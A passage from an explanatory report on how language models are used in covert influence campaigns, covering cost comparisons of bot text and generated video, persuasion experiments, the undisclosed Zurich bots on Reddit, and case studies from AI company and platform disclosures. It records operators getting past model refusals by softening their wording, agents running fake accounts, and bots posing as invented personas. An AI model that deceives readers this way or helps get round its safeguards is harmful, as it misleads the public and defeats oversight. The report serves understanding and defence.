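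These estimates assume the same effects as in survey experiments, where people had agreed to take part, so real campaigns would probably be less persuasive. The estimates also depend heavily on the price of a view. The same paper cites Google data with prices of $2.70 to $8.10 per thousand views for non-skippable YouTube advertisements. At those prices and with the same assumed effect, conventional persuasion would cost about $5 to $16 per voter, well below the cost of using the chatbot.

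Covert text campaigns mostly avoid paying for views by replying in threads that already have readers. This saves money but makes *V* hard to predict. *e* may also be close to zero, and if it is zero, the campaign persuades nobody, however much it spends. Even a small absolute error in *e* can change the cost per person persuaded a hundredfold. At two million views, an effect of one in 2,000 means 1,000 people persuaded at about $8 each, while one in 200,000 means ten people at about $820 each.

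The formula counts each view separately, which may undervalue text. Fabricated consensus depends on readers seeing many accounts agree, so forty comments under one article might have an effect that no single comment could. The formula may also overvalue both text and video when the same people see the campaign repeatedly, since they can't be persuaded afresh each time.

### The case for video

A video campaign usually needs fewer clips than a text campaign needs posts, though the comparison so far has assumed equal numbers. A reply has to suit its thread and is of little use elsewhere, whereas a recommendation feed can show one clip to millions of people who don't follow the account. An operator could make and check about 10,800 clips for the price of the checked text campaign. If the 100,000 text posts got two million views in total, a single clip with two million views would match that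 total.

Such hits are too rare for an operator to count on. If each clip had a one-in-10,800 chance of reaching two million people, an operator who posted 10,800 clips would still have a 37% chance of getting no hits. A large operator can bear that risk more easily than the stadium consultancy, which has to influence one council vote by a deadline. Text operators can also benefit from the feed by commenting under other people's popular videos, and they pay only for the comment.

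Reusing footage would bring the cost of video even closer to that of text. If the operator used each generated clip in fifty posts with different captions, it would need 2,000 clips instead of 100,000. Generation would fall to about $1,300, including rejects, and the whole campaign would cost about $9,500 even if staff checked every version. That is only 16% more than text, so video would need only a modest advantage in views to cost less per view. However, investigators could match the repeated footage across accounts, much as they matched identical wording from copy-and-paste bots.

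Falling prices also favour video. Tech.co's *Google’s New AI Video Model Veo 2 Costs 50 Cents a Second* reported a price ten times what Veo 3.1 Lite costs now. Google listed Gemini Omni Flash at about $0.10 per second in August 2026, and by late November the newer Omni 1.2 Flash cost about $0.07. But cheap services can disappear. Sora 2 cost $0.10 per second until OpenAI shut it down in September 2026 with no direct replacement, according to the company's *Sora 2* page.

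The price of generating text has fallen just as sharply, but this makes little difference to a campaign that pays people to check its posts. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reports that OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by about 80% in July 2026, three weeks after launch, while under pressure from cheaper Chinese open-weight models. For the 100,000 posts in the example, the cut saved about $64, less than 1% of the cost of checking them.

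If video prices fell another eightfold, to about $0.006 per second, a checked clip would cost only twice as much as a checked post. At the wage used above, a ten-second clip that takes an hour to film and edit costs $5.47, while a generated clip that someone has checked costs about 75 cents. This may help explain why operators are using more generated video, even though text remains cheaper. If operators stop checking their output, text regains most of its cost advantage, because at current prices the cost of a post falls by almost 99% and that of a generated clip by only a third.

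## How fake accounts and machine-written messages influence readers

A fake account can influence people without winning an argument. It can make a claim familiar, make it look popular, mislead readers about what their neighbours think, or drive opponents out of a discussion. Language models also make it practical to argue with readers individually, and most of the recent experiments have tested this kind of persuasion.

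### Repetition

People tend to rate a statement as truer if they have seen or heard it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* describes the usual experiment. Participants read statements whose truth they are unlikely to know, and later rate the truth of a mixture of those statements and new ones. The effect is the difference between their ratings of the repeated and new statements. Researchers have found it in people aged 5 to 80, and with trivia, rumours, opinions, marketing claims and fake headlines.

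In a 2018 study of fake news by Pennycook, Cannon and Rand, people rated a false headline as more accurate after seeing it just once before, and a warning that fact-checkers disputed the headline did not remove the effect, according to *Distractions, analytical thinking and falling for fake news*. The team attributed the effect to fluency, meaning that people process a familiar statement more easily and take that ease as a sign of truth.

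Seeing false claims repeatedly has a modest effect on how accurate those claims seem, and it may not change what people do. *Measuring the effects of misinformation exposure and beliefs on behavioural intentions* compared people who had seen false anti-vaccine headlines several times with people who had seen them once. Repetition raised the average accuracy rating from 2.18 to 2.56, or 0.33 standard deviations, which would move someone from the middle of a group to about the 63rd percentile. Repetition did not change whether people intended to have the vaccine.

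The effect of repetition also depends on what readers are doing when they first see a claim. In *An initial accuracy focus reduces the effect of prior exposure*, participants who first rated headlines for interest later judged them more accurate than new ones, while those who first rated them for truthfulness did not. People scrolling through a feed are probably closer to the first group. The sixty accounts that repost Marta could therefore make a claim about stadium jobs feel truer to residents who see it more than once without stopping to consider it.

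Repetition may help a false claim spread even among people who don't believe it. *Distractions, analytical thinking and falling for fake news* cites an experiment by Effron and Raj in which participants thought it less wrong to share a headline labelled as false after seeing it several times, whether or not they believed it.

### Visible approval

Likes and upvotes affect how later readers judge a comment. Ordinary data can't easily show this, because good comments attract approval anyway, so Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor randomly changed ratings on a news site similar to Reddit. Their experiment covered 101,281 comments over five months, according to MIT News' *How online ratings affect your judgment*. The Living Library's *Social Influence Bias* reports that a fake positive rating made further positive ratings 32% more likely and raised final ratings by 25% on average. Fake negative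 ratings did not build up in the same way, because other users corrected them.

An operator therefore has more to gain from promoting its own comments than from voting down its critics'. At the prices quoted earlier, fifty likes for one of Marta's comments would cost about 5 euro cents. Many sites also show highly rated comments first, so bought likes can bring a comment more readers as well as a better reception. But a higher rating doesn't show that anyone changed their mind about the subject. The size of the effect also depended on the topic and on whether the opinions came from users' friends or enemies.

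### Fabricated consensus and abuse

Fabricated consensus changes what people think others believe, so a campaign can succeed without changing anyone's own opinion of the issue. A resident who dislikes a proposed stadium but thinks most of the town wants it may decide not to speak at the council meeting, and a councillor with the same impression may vote for the plan.

In classic experiments on social pressure in the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people to compare the lengths of lines after several actors had given the same wrong answer aloud. Participants gave the wrong answer too about a third of the time, but far less often when one actor answered correctly. The effect may well be weaker online, because Asch's participants sat in a room with the people they were contradicting, whereas someone reading comments can close the page. Still, the result with a lone dissenter suggests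 why a bot operator would want to silence critics as well as invent supporters.

Abuse is one way to silence critics. If a thread has 30 critics and 10 supporters, driving away 20 critics would make the two sides look even, just as adding 20 fake supporters would. Researchers can't ethically harass people to see whether they leave, so good estimates of the effect are scarce. Users in Muchnik's experiment corrected unfair negative ratings, and bystanders may similarly defend the target of public abuse. But neither bystanders nor outside investigators can see abuse sent in private messages unless the target shares it.

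### Tailored argument

Fears about AI propaganda often centre on microtargeting, which means adapting a message to the reader's personal details. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) found some support for these fears in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*. GPT-4 debated people one to one and was more persuasive when it had personal information about its opponent.

Larger trials have found much smaller gains from personalising messages. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, gave models each participant's initial opinion and the reasons for it, and in some versions nine demographic and political details. Personalisation added 0.43 percentage points on average to the shift in opinion, and no method of personalising added more than 1 point. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political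 persuasion using AI*, also found that customised messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

Responding to what someone has just written seems to persuade them more than knowing who they are. In two studies by Hackenburg and colleagues, conversations with a model moved opinions 41% and 52% more than a 200-word message from the same model. Argyle and colleagues found no clear gain from interaction, but their study was smaller. A bot gets this benefit only if the reader keeps replying.

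### How persuasive machine-written text is

Most propaganda posts are static messages, and the early experiments tested this kind of text. In 2024 Goldstein and colleagues compared articles from real foreign propaganda campaigns with articles by GPT-3, a model from 2020. The machine-written articles were nearly as persuasive, and became more so when a person edited the instructions or picked the best results. In *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, Bai, Voelkel and colleagues (2025) showed in three experiments with 4,829 people that machine-written messages could shift attitudes even on polarised subjects such as an assault weapons ban.

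Hackenburg and colleagues published the largest trials in *Science* in 2025. Across three experiments, 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues and rated their agreement from 0 to 100. A typical conversation moved opinions by about 9 points relative to a control group. Static 200-word messages moved them by about 7, judging from the reported differences. A month after talking to GPT-4o, participants kept between 36% and 42% of the initial shift.

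The same year, Lin and colleagues reported in *Nature* on trials of chatbots that argued about candidates in American, Canadian and Polish elections. Petrova (2025) summarised both sets of trials in *AI can change political opinions* and noted that the chatbots often outperformed television advertisements. This comparison was indirect, because the figures for advertisements came from earlier experiments with different participants.

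Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, compared chatbots with a campaign video in one experiment. Talking to a chatbot raised the share of people who supported in-state college tuition for illegal immigrants by about 20 percentage points, while a video of 30 to 60 seconds raised it by 13.5. The conversations took longer than the video, so part of their advantage may come from the extra time people spent on the subject.

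AI models have since proved more persuasive than professional persuaders. In Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues' *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), participants chatted with either an AI or a human persuader, without knowing which. The human persuaders included professional charity canvassers and debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The table shows the average shift in opinion, compared with people who chatted about a neutral topic.

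| Persuader | Shift in opinion (points) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching with the AI | 9.7 |
| AI with human message length and speed | about 10 |
| AI without limits | 13 to 14 |

Without limits, the AI wrote 294 words per message and answered at once. When the team held it to about 55 words and made it wait a minute and a half before each reply, it did no better than the coached debaters. Comments in a thread are usually closer to 55 words than to 294, so a language model that writes ordinary propaganda comments may be only about as persuasive as a very good human writer. Its main advantage would then be the cost savings described earlier.

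Most of the effect had faded when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

### Facts, accuracy and action

Much of language models' success at persuasion seems to come from claims that sound like facts. In the 2025 trials by Hackenburg and colleagues, models told to use facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Storytelling and appeals to moral values were less effective than facts. Each additional checkable claim was associated with a further shift of about 0.3 points.

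Training mattered more than size. The team estimated that a model built with ten times the computing power would gain about 1.6 points, whereas two versions of GPT-4o that were the same size but trained differently were 3.5 points apart. The team also trained a separate model to choose, from several draft replies, the one most likely to change the participant's mind. This raised a small open-weight model from about 6 points to 9, matching the older GPT-4o. Restricting access to the largest commercial models would therefore not keep persuasive AI away from propagandists.

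The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. Fact-checking software rated 81% of all claims in the trials as accurate. For the newer GPT-4o, the share was 62% when it was instructed to use information and 78% when it used other strategies. In the most persuasive conditions, nearly 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with an average of 16%.

The errors themselves probably don't persuade readers. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to fabricate information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. The errors more likely arise because a model that has to produce many claims runs short of true ones. Readers are poor at noticing false claims. In the 2026 contest with human experts, Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.05) between the share of a persuader's claims that were false and participants' sense that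 their partner had lied.

Researchers disagree about how much facts explain chatbots' persuasiveness. Lin and colleagues found that chatbots were less persuasive when forbidden to use facts. Chen and colleagues object that such a ban may simply make a model worse at conversation. In their second study, an instruction to use information raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's effect from 17 to 20 percentage points but cut GPT-5's from 20 to 11. A conversation's reliance on named sources and numbers barely predicted whether it changed the participant's mind. Calls to action were a much better predictor, though a model may urge action because the participant already sounds convinced. The number of claims in a conversation still looks like a useful guide to how persuasive it will be, but telling a model to use facts doesn't work for every model.

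Getting people to act is a different task from changing their opinions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had models ask British adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. Across two studies with 14,779 people, a conversation made signing 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points more likely. The strategies that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures, and arguing from facts about the issue produced the fewest of the eight strategies tested. The conversations increased signing mostly among people who already agreed with the cause, but changed opinions mostly among those who did not. A campaign that wants a crowd at a protest, as the "Resisters" Page did, may therefore do better by looking for existing sympathisers than by winning over opponents. An investigator who checks only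 whether a campaign is changing opinions could miss its effect on people who already agree with it.

### The undisclosed bots on Reddit

Researchers at the University of Zurich tested AI persuasion on people who, unlike all of those participants, did not know they were in a study. They chose r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with almost four million users where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Posters can award a "delta" to a reply that changes their view, even partly.

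The team's extended abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes the experiment. Between November 2024 and March 2025, semi-automated accounts replied to 1,061 posts, and a researcher reviewed every comment. The team randomly assigned each post to one of three kinds of reply:

| Type of reply | Share that won a delta |
|---|---|
| Generic, based only on the post | 16.8% |
| Personalised, using traits inferred from the poster's history | 18.0% |
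| Written by a model trained on the forum's past winning comments | 9.0% |
| Human comments, for comparison | 2.7% |

According to the abstract, the AI replies were three to six times as persuasive as the human baseline, and the personalised ones ranked above 98% of the forum's most successful human debaters. No user, according to the same abstract, suggested that AI might have written the comments.

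404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reported that bots on a Reddit forum posed as a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The forum's users had not agreed to take part, and software had guessed the age, ethnicity and politics of some of them without their knowledge. The ethics committee at the researchers' university had approved the study, but the forum's moderators learned of it only afterwards. Live Science's *AI researchers ran a secret experiment on Reddit users* quotes the moderators' statement to users: "We think this was wrong." The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had studied persuasion using an offline archive of the same forum, without deceiving anyone. Reddit's chief lawyer called the study "improper and highly unethical", and the university said that it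 would not publish the results, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*.

The comparison with humans is the weakest part of the study. The team randomised which kind of AI reply a post received, but not whether a person or an AI replied. Its software also skipped posts that required recent knowledge, which may have left easier subjects. Invented experience probably helped the AI replies too, as Willison objected. A delta records that someone who had asked for counterarguments acknowledged a good one, which is weak evidence of a lasting change of mind.

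The team also left out posts that were later deleted, which cut the sample from 1,061 posts to 478. This exclusion alone probably doesn't explain the result. If the three groups were about equal in size, the AI replies won roughly 70 deltas. Even if every reply under a deleted post had failed, the AI success rate would be about 6.6%, still more than twice the human rate.

The comparisons between the AI replies are more trustworthy because the team assigned the types of reply at random. With around 160 posts in each group, the gap between personalised and generic replies was about two deltas, so profiling the posters achieved little or nothing. Replies that imitated the forum's winning comments did worse than those from a general model. Both results fit the 2025 trials by Hackenburg and colleagues, in which personal data added less than a point and training a model to copy successful conversations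 had no measurable benefit.

Reddit's software eventually shadowbanned 21 of the team's 34 accounts, hiding their posts from everyone else without telling the account holder, 404 Media reported. That the forum's users didn't complain over four months is therefore poor evidence that the accounts were undetectable. It does show that a lack of complaints doesn't mean a forum is free of bots.

### Text and video

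Wittenberg, Tappin and colleagues (2021), in *The (minimal) persuasive advantage of political video over text*, distinguished believing that an event happened from changing one's opinion because of it, two things that people often confuse. Their two experiments involved 7,609 Americans and used 72 clips, some from political advertisements and some about COVID-19. For each clip, participants watched the video, read a detailed transcript or received nothing.

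| Difference in standard deviations | Political advertisements | COVID-19 clips |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that the event happened, video against text | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Change in attitude, video against text | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Change in attitude, text against nothing | 0.07 | 0.14 |

Video made events considerably more believable than text did, but was only slightly more persuasive. That difference was still large relative to text's own small effect. Adding the last two rows suggests that video changed attitudes about twice as much as text did. At that rate, the checked video campaign in the previous section, which cost nine times as much as its text equivalent, would need about four and a half times the views to be equally cost-effective.

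Video's real advantage over text could be smaller than the experiments found, because they used transcripts, and text written to be read would probably have persuaded better. The advantage could also be larger, because the experiments made sure that participants encountered both formats, while in a feed video may attract more attention. The research team raised this last caveat, as Hendrix (2021) reported in *Researchers*.

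Experiments have begun to test AI-generated video. Utah Valley University's *Study Finds AI-Generated Videos Influence Voters as Effectively as Authentic Political Content* (2026) reports that deepfakes shaped voters' opinions as effectively as real footage, and that most viewers failed to recognise them. This suggests that an operator can generate a video instead of filming one with little loss of influence, but it does not show that either kind of video is more persuasive than text. *Let's Get Reel* (2026) compared AI-generated video with text in an experiment on international relations. The researchers expected the video to produce the strongest emotional response, but it did not.

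Video is therefore most useful to a campaign that needs people to believe an event happened, such as a councillor taking a bribe. Written comments are likely to work nearly as well for a campaign that only wants people to think a stadium would be good for the town.

### A conversation and a stranger's reply

Nearly all the trials of AI persuasion paid people to discuss politics. In the contest with human experts, the median conversation lasted 14 minutes. A resident who comes across Marta's comment while scrolling may read it for a few seconds and has no reason to answer. Even the AI that had to write short messages made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, or roughly two per message. Someone who reads a single comment therefore sees only a fraction of the claims that participants saw.

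In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) measured how persuasive a chatbot is in ordinary use. They gave 3,160 registered voters a chatbot for everyday tasks. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against the user's position on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation about the same policy.

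The eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a question about paying everyone $1,500 a month, the covert persuasion shifted answers by 1 percentage point, which is too small to distinguish from zero, and the open conversation shifted them by 21 points.

The chatbot's covert remarks persuaded people less than the open conversation did, and lack of opportunity explains only part of the difference. The chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never saw it raised. But even among people who received the argument, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations, less than a fifth of the open conversation's effect. The covert remarks were about as short as a typical social media post, with a median of 54 words on the subject per conversation, compared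 with 212 in the open chat. People whose habits gave the chatbot more openings received more than twice as many of these remarks but were no more persuaded.

A bot on a social platform could have an advantage over this chatbot because it can go straight to threads about the stadium instead of waiting for the subject to come up. But it could also be less persuasive because it is a stranger, whereas the participants had used their chatbot for a month before it began to argue with them. A private chatbot also can't imitate other accounts backing up a bot's comment, so the experiment doesn't show how fabricated consensus affects readers.

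Readers who sense a motive may also resist persuasion. The participants whose chatbot argued covertly rated it as slightly more biased than the control group did, and were less willing to keep using it. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) found that ChatGPT was worse at correcting economic misconceptions when people saw it as politically biased. Hackenburg and colleagues note that labelling a message as AI-written does not appear to make it less persuasive. Telling readers who is behind an account may therefore protect them better than telling them that software wrote its posts.

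Estimates of a campaign's effect depend heavily on which experiment they are based on. If 10,000 residents read the consultancy's comments, the result for the open conversation would imply about 2,100 converts, while the result for covert persuasion would imply about 100, with a margin of error that includes zero.

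## How recent campaigns have used language models

Most published cases show only part of a campaign. An AI company can see operators plan a campaign and write its posts, but it can't see what happens after the posts leave its service. A social media platform can see what the accounts do next, but it often has to infer how the operators used software. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes nine influence operations that used the company's model, Claude. The company picked its most notable and novel cases, so they are a poor guide to the average campaign.

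The table lists the main cases from 2024 to 2026, roughly in order of how much of the work software did.

| Campaign | Operator | Target | Fake accounts or identities | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian bot farm, 2024 | State broadcaster RT and the Federal Security Service | United States and other countries | 968 accounts on X | US investigation with foreign partners |
| "Social Research Center" | Russians, possibly heirs to the Wagner Group's propaganda arm | Latin America | An invented head, "Mia Clark" | Operators' ChatGPT accounts |
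| Fake journalists | Unidentified people in Iran | Readers of foreign affairs sites | 7 invented journalists | Operators' ChatGPT accounts |
| Malaysian election platform | Technology company in Istanbul | Malaysian voters | About 1,000 accounts on X | Anthropic's internal detection |
| Bangladeshi fake news | One person | Rural supporters of the Awami League party | Unknown | Anthropic's internal investigation |
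| Comment network | For-hire group in Israel | Eight countries, including France | 1,259 accounts on Facebook and Instagram | Meta's investigation |
| Agent-run Iranian campaign | Iranian state, according to US officials | Americans | 35 accounts on Facebook and Instagram, if Meta described the same network | Meta's investigation and US intelligence |
| Agent-run Israeli campaign | Private company in Tel Aviv | Israeli voters | Thousands on four platforms | Platforms and US intelligence |

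### Early cases

In July 2024 the Justice Department (2024) announced a search of 968 accounts on X that belonged to a Russian bot farm. According to the investigators' affidavits, RT developed the system and Russia's Federal Security Service operated it. The bot farm used AI to help create the profiles, many of which posed as Americans, and its operators used them to promote messages that suited the Russian government. X suspended the remaining accounts.

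*Generative Propaganda* (Wack et al., 2025) compares articles that a propaganda site with ties to Russia published before and after it adopted a language model. The site published more afterwards and covered a wider range of subjects. In a survey experiment, the later articles were about as persuasive as the earlier ones. A study of one site can't rule out other causes for the changes, such as a bigger budget, but the finding on persuasiveness fits the experiments in which machine-written propaganda was nearly as persuasive as propaganda written by people.

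### Campaigns that people ran, with help from a model

The simplest operation among Anthropic's nine cases was Kenyan. A single operator chose the subject, talking points and hashtags, and had Claude turn them into batches of 50 tweets that looked like spontaneous comments. Many praised the energy minister for stopping a rise in electricity prices. Others claimed that the opposition coalition was falling apart before the 2027 election. The operator used the same template to advertise retail brands. Anthropic found the account after a tip from OpenAI and saw no sign that the tweets influenced anyone outside the network. It could not establish who had ordered the tweets, though their content favoured the ruling coalition.

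In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed two operations that relied on people even more. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* calls the first "Dark Clark". Its Russian operators ran a "Social Research Center", which claimed to study the Indian diaspora in Latin America. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reported that the centre recruited local researchers who apparently did not know they were working for Russians. These researchers, not ChatGPT, seem to have written much of what the centre published. The operators mainly wanted to damage Ukraine's reputation, but they also seem to have tried to influence politics in Argentina and Bolivia.

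The operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to an unidentified superior, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). They also used it to make fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, and some of the resulting claims spread far enough to prompt fact-checks and official denials. Huo (2026) noted in *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* that the reports shed light on campaigns nobody had previously attributed to Russia. But the operators had reason to exaggerate their success to a superior, so those claims need outside confirmation. OpenAI didn't name a specific group, but its evidence pointed towards Politology, which reportedly took over influence work from the late Yevgeny Prigozhin and his Wagner Group.

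In the second operation, people who appeared to be in Iran posed as seven invented journalists and pitched articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran to online publications. They used ChatGPT to improve the articles and help with the pitches. About a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 of the articles between July 2025 and October 2026. The operators also generated batches of comments in English and Persian for social media.

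The comments attracted few likes, views or replies, while one of the outlets that ran the articles had nearly two million followers on Facebook. Followers don't necessarily read a given article, but getting that outlet to publish probably did more for the operation than all its comments. An investigator who searched only for bots would have found the comments and missed the articles.

### Software as the production line

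The operators of the Malaysian platform used Claude to write code as well as text. With its help they built a system that combined census data, election results and millions of voter records to identify sensitive issues of race, religion and royalty in all 222 parliamentary constituencies. The system also managed about 1,000 fake accounts on X and made new ones look established before using them. Another part of the system scraped Malaysian journalism, had the model rewrite it, and published it under invented bylines on a fake news site, "Malaysia Pulse". The site also carried articles from Russian and Chinese state-aligned media with the attribution removed.

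Anthropic traced the platform to a technology company in Istanbul that sold access to it while presenting it as a defence against disinformation. Claude refused some of the work, including a dossier it identified as political defamation, and the operators toned down their wording so they could continue.

Much about the platform's effect remains uncertain. Its dashboards showed millions of views for one senior official's account, but these figures come from the seller, which benefits from high numbers. Anthropic also saw a request for one million artificial views for the prime minister's account, though this doesn't show that he or anyone in his office made the request. To supply all those views, each of the platform's own accounts would have had to provide about a thousand. The seller also sought a contract with Malaysia's communications regulator, apparently without success.

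The Bangladeshi operation automated more of the routine work and needed only one person. The operator, in the northern district of Gaibandha, wrote a program that asked Claude for a fixed batch of material each time it ran:

- 15 headlines
- 3 detailed false stories
- 15 descriptions for an image generator

Other software turned the results into audio and video, then scheduled the videos for YouTube weeks in advance. The operator rotated among 29 Claude accounts and put "fake news" in the program's file name.

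The known output was at least 1,500 headlines and 300 stories, from about a hundred runs of the program. All of it supported the Awami League, which lost power in 2024, and much of it accused the party's opponents of being foreign agents. The operator wanted language simple enough for villagers and assumed they believed the stories were real news. Matching videos appeared on several Facebook, YouTube and TikTok channels. Anthropic could not identify every channel involved and found no proof that the party had directed or paid for the work.

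In both cases the model wrote material on request without reading the audience's replies. Once an investigator has found some of this output, a fixed format makes the rest easier to recognise, because every batch has the same structure even when no two stories share a sentence.

### Software that joins the conversation

The operators of the Israeli network in Meta's August 2026 report connected the automated accounts that promoted its main accounts to an AI platform, which wrote replies to suit each post. If the stadium consultancy had used this method, each of its sixty bots would have replied to Marta in different words instead of reposting her.

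The network ran separate campaigns, which Meta believes were for several clients. It attacked candidates before France's 2026 municipal elections, supported particular parties in Togo and Gabon, and criticised the governments of Iran and Angola. A small group of its bots also commented on the campaign for mayor of New York. Meta linked the network to individuals in Israel but did not name the clients.

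The network spent only about $100 on advertising, but about 248,000 accounts followed it on Instagram and 32,500 followed its Pages. A network from France and Spain in the same report spent about $21,400 and had 184,200 followers on its Pages. Automated comments may therefore have partly replaced paid advertisements. It's also possible that many of the followers were fake, since a group that sells popularity can inflate its own follower counts.

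A campaign linked to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, an exiled opposition group, used AI in private conversations. According to Anthropic, the operators had an AI agent study about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist and then chat with the activist's contacts in the same style. As far as the company knows, the contacts did not realise they were talking to an AI-assisted account. The operators also used the agent to send an invented news headline to more than 30 people at once.

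These private conversations resemble the persuasion experiments more than comment threads do, because the target knows the supposed speaker and keeps replying. They are also much harder to detect from outside, because strangers cannot see the messages and the account has a real history. The campaign was not autonomous. At least four people involved worked for the group's official media, and a committee approved material before it went out. Anthropic could not tell how far the group's leadership controlled the work, or how many real people engaged with the posts.

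### Campaigns run by agents

The strongest claims about automation come from a New York Times investigation, *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns* (Frenkel, Tan and Volz, 2026). US officials and security researchers told the newspaper that groups in Iran, China and Israel had built AI agents from Chinese open-weight models. Hundreds of these agents reportedly opened fake accounts, wrote posts and coordinated messages with very little human help. In most cases the operators had switched off the safeguards that would normally make a model refuse. The officials considered the campaigns crude, and investigators detected them.

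One of the Israeli campaigns ran over the summer of 2026. A US official said a Tel Aviv company, founded by former employees of the spyware firm NSO Group, had used agents to create thousands of accounts on Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and X. The accounts replied to posts and comments about Israel's coming national elections. Some of their posts supported Benjamin Netanyahu, the prime minister, and others opposed him, so it is hard to tell from the content who the client was, if there was one. The newspaper's sources said the Chinese campaign was state-backed, but gave few details of what it did.

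The Iranian campaign is easier to check, because Meta described what appears to be the same network a month earlier.

| | Frenkel and colleagues | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | The Iranian state | "Actors in Iran" |
| Followers | Nearly 80,000 | About 79,400 |
| Identities | Ordinary Americans in major cities | Activists, students and designers in cities such as Washington and San Diego |
| Approach | Tagged journalists and politicians in comments | Tagged journalists and politicians in posts |
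| Content | Memes and criticism of Republicans | Memes, criticism of Republicans, immigration, Israel and the Palestinians |
| Role of AI | Agents created and ran the accounts | Some of the content was AI-generated |

The two descriptions agree on nearly everything except the role of AI. Meta removed only 4 Facebook accounts and 31 Instagram accounts, which one or two people could easily run by hand. Meta also wrote in its report that threat actors had not yet deployed agents "extensively at scale". It describes automated workflows elsewhere in the report, but its example is the Israeli comment network.

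There may be an innocent explanation. Agents running on the operators' own computers leave no records with an AI company, and their accounts might look much like any others to Meta. US intelligence may have seen the operators' systems, or the network may have had more accounts on other platforms. The officials may also have used "agents" loosely, to mean software that a person was directing quite closely. Frenkel and colleagues relied partly on officials who were not authorised to speak publicly, and others can't examine their evidence.

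It is fairly certain that an Iranian network posed as Americans and attracted almost 80,000 followers, but much less certain that AI agents ran it. The newspaper's report is good reason to doubt that autonomous campaigns are still only a theoretical risk. But it doesn't quite overturn Schroeder and Badji's finding, because crude campaigns with an unknown amount of human direction are not fully autonomous swarms.

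### What language models have changed

Meta found that every network in its August 2026 report used generative AI, and called this a meaningful change from a year earlier. The report includes only networks that Meta caught and chose to write about, and Meta might not be able to tell when an operator used AI only to draft text in private.

Volume has risen less than the technology would allow. The largest count in Anthropic's cases is 8,913 articles, from a commercial network of about 70 fake news sites. That is far below the 15 million or more tweets, many of them copied, that Musser estimated for each of several older state-linked networks. However, a small group can now produce more original writing. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) accepts that generative AI can raise the quantity and quality of foreign campaigns, but notes that their influence on public opinion is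 still in question.

Language is much less of an obstacle than it was in 2017, when false amplification on Facebook still required people who spoke the target language. The commercial network published in about 20 languages. Iranian state propaganda bodies used Claude to turn official intelligence bulletins into material in six languages, including Urdu, Malay and Spanish, and planned to expand to 20. Knowledge of local politics is harder to automate, which may be why the Russians behind the "Social Research Center" still hired local researchers.

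Campaigns also use language models for office work. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts from China that asked ChatGPT to polish work reports, tidy lists of usernames and write code for managing social media accounts. In the Central African Republic, a Russian-speaking operator who supplied propaganda to a radio station used Claude to draft employment contracts that demanded loyalty to the country's president and to Russia. The operator also used it to score employees' articles and recommend whom to dismiss. Anthropic linked this person to Politology, which also appears in OpenAI's evidence on "Dark Clark".

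Administrative use of language models helps investigators because internal documents tend to reveal details that public posts conceal, such as job titles, targets and the chain of command. Only the AI company can see these documents, though, and it stops seeing them if the operator switches to an open-weight model.

Campaigns can now manage with fewer people, but most still have staff. One operator still employs journalists and uses software to decide which of them to sack. The Internet Research Agency had more than eighty people working on American audiences in 2016. The Bangladeshi operator worked alone, and Anthropic believes that Russian state-media employees who used Claude produced what would normally take a team of editors. Anthropic's claim is a judgement, and nobody has published a comparison of the same campaign with and without a model.

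Fake personas have also become more detailed. Meta uses the term "full-stack synthetic personas" for accounts whose photos, videos, biographies and published work are all AI-generated. The Russian network behind the "International Burke Institute" gave its fictitious analysts matching portraits and videos in which they spoke to the camera. It also placed research papers by fictitious authors on real academic sites. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) reports banning the ChatGPT accounts that promoted the institute. Despite this detail, the effort attracted very few followers.

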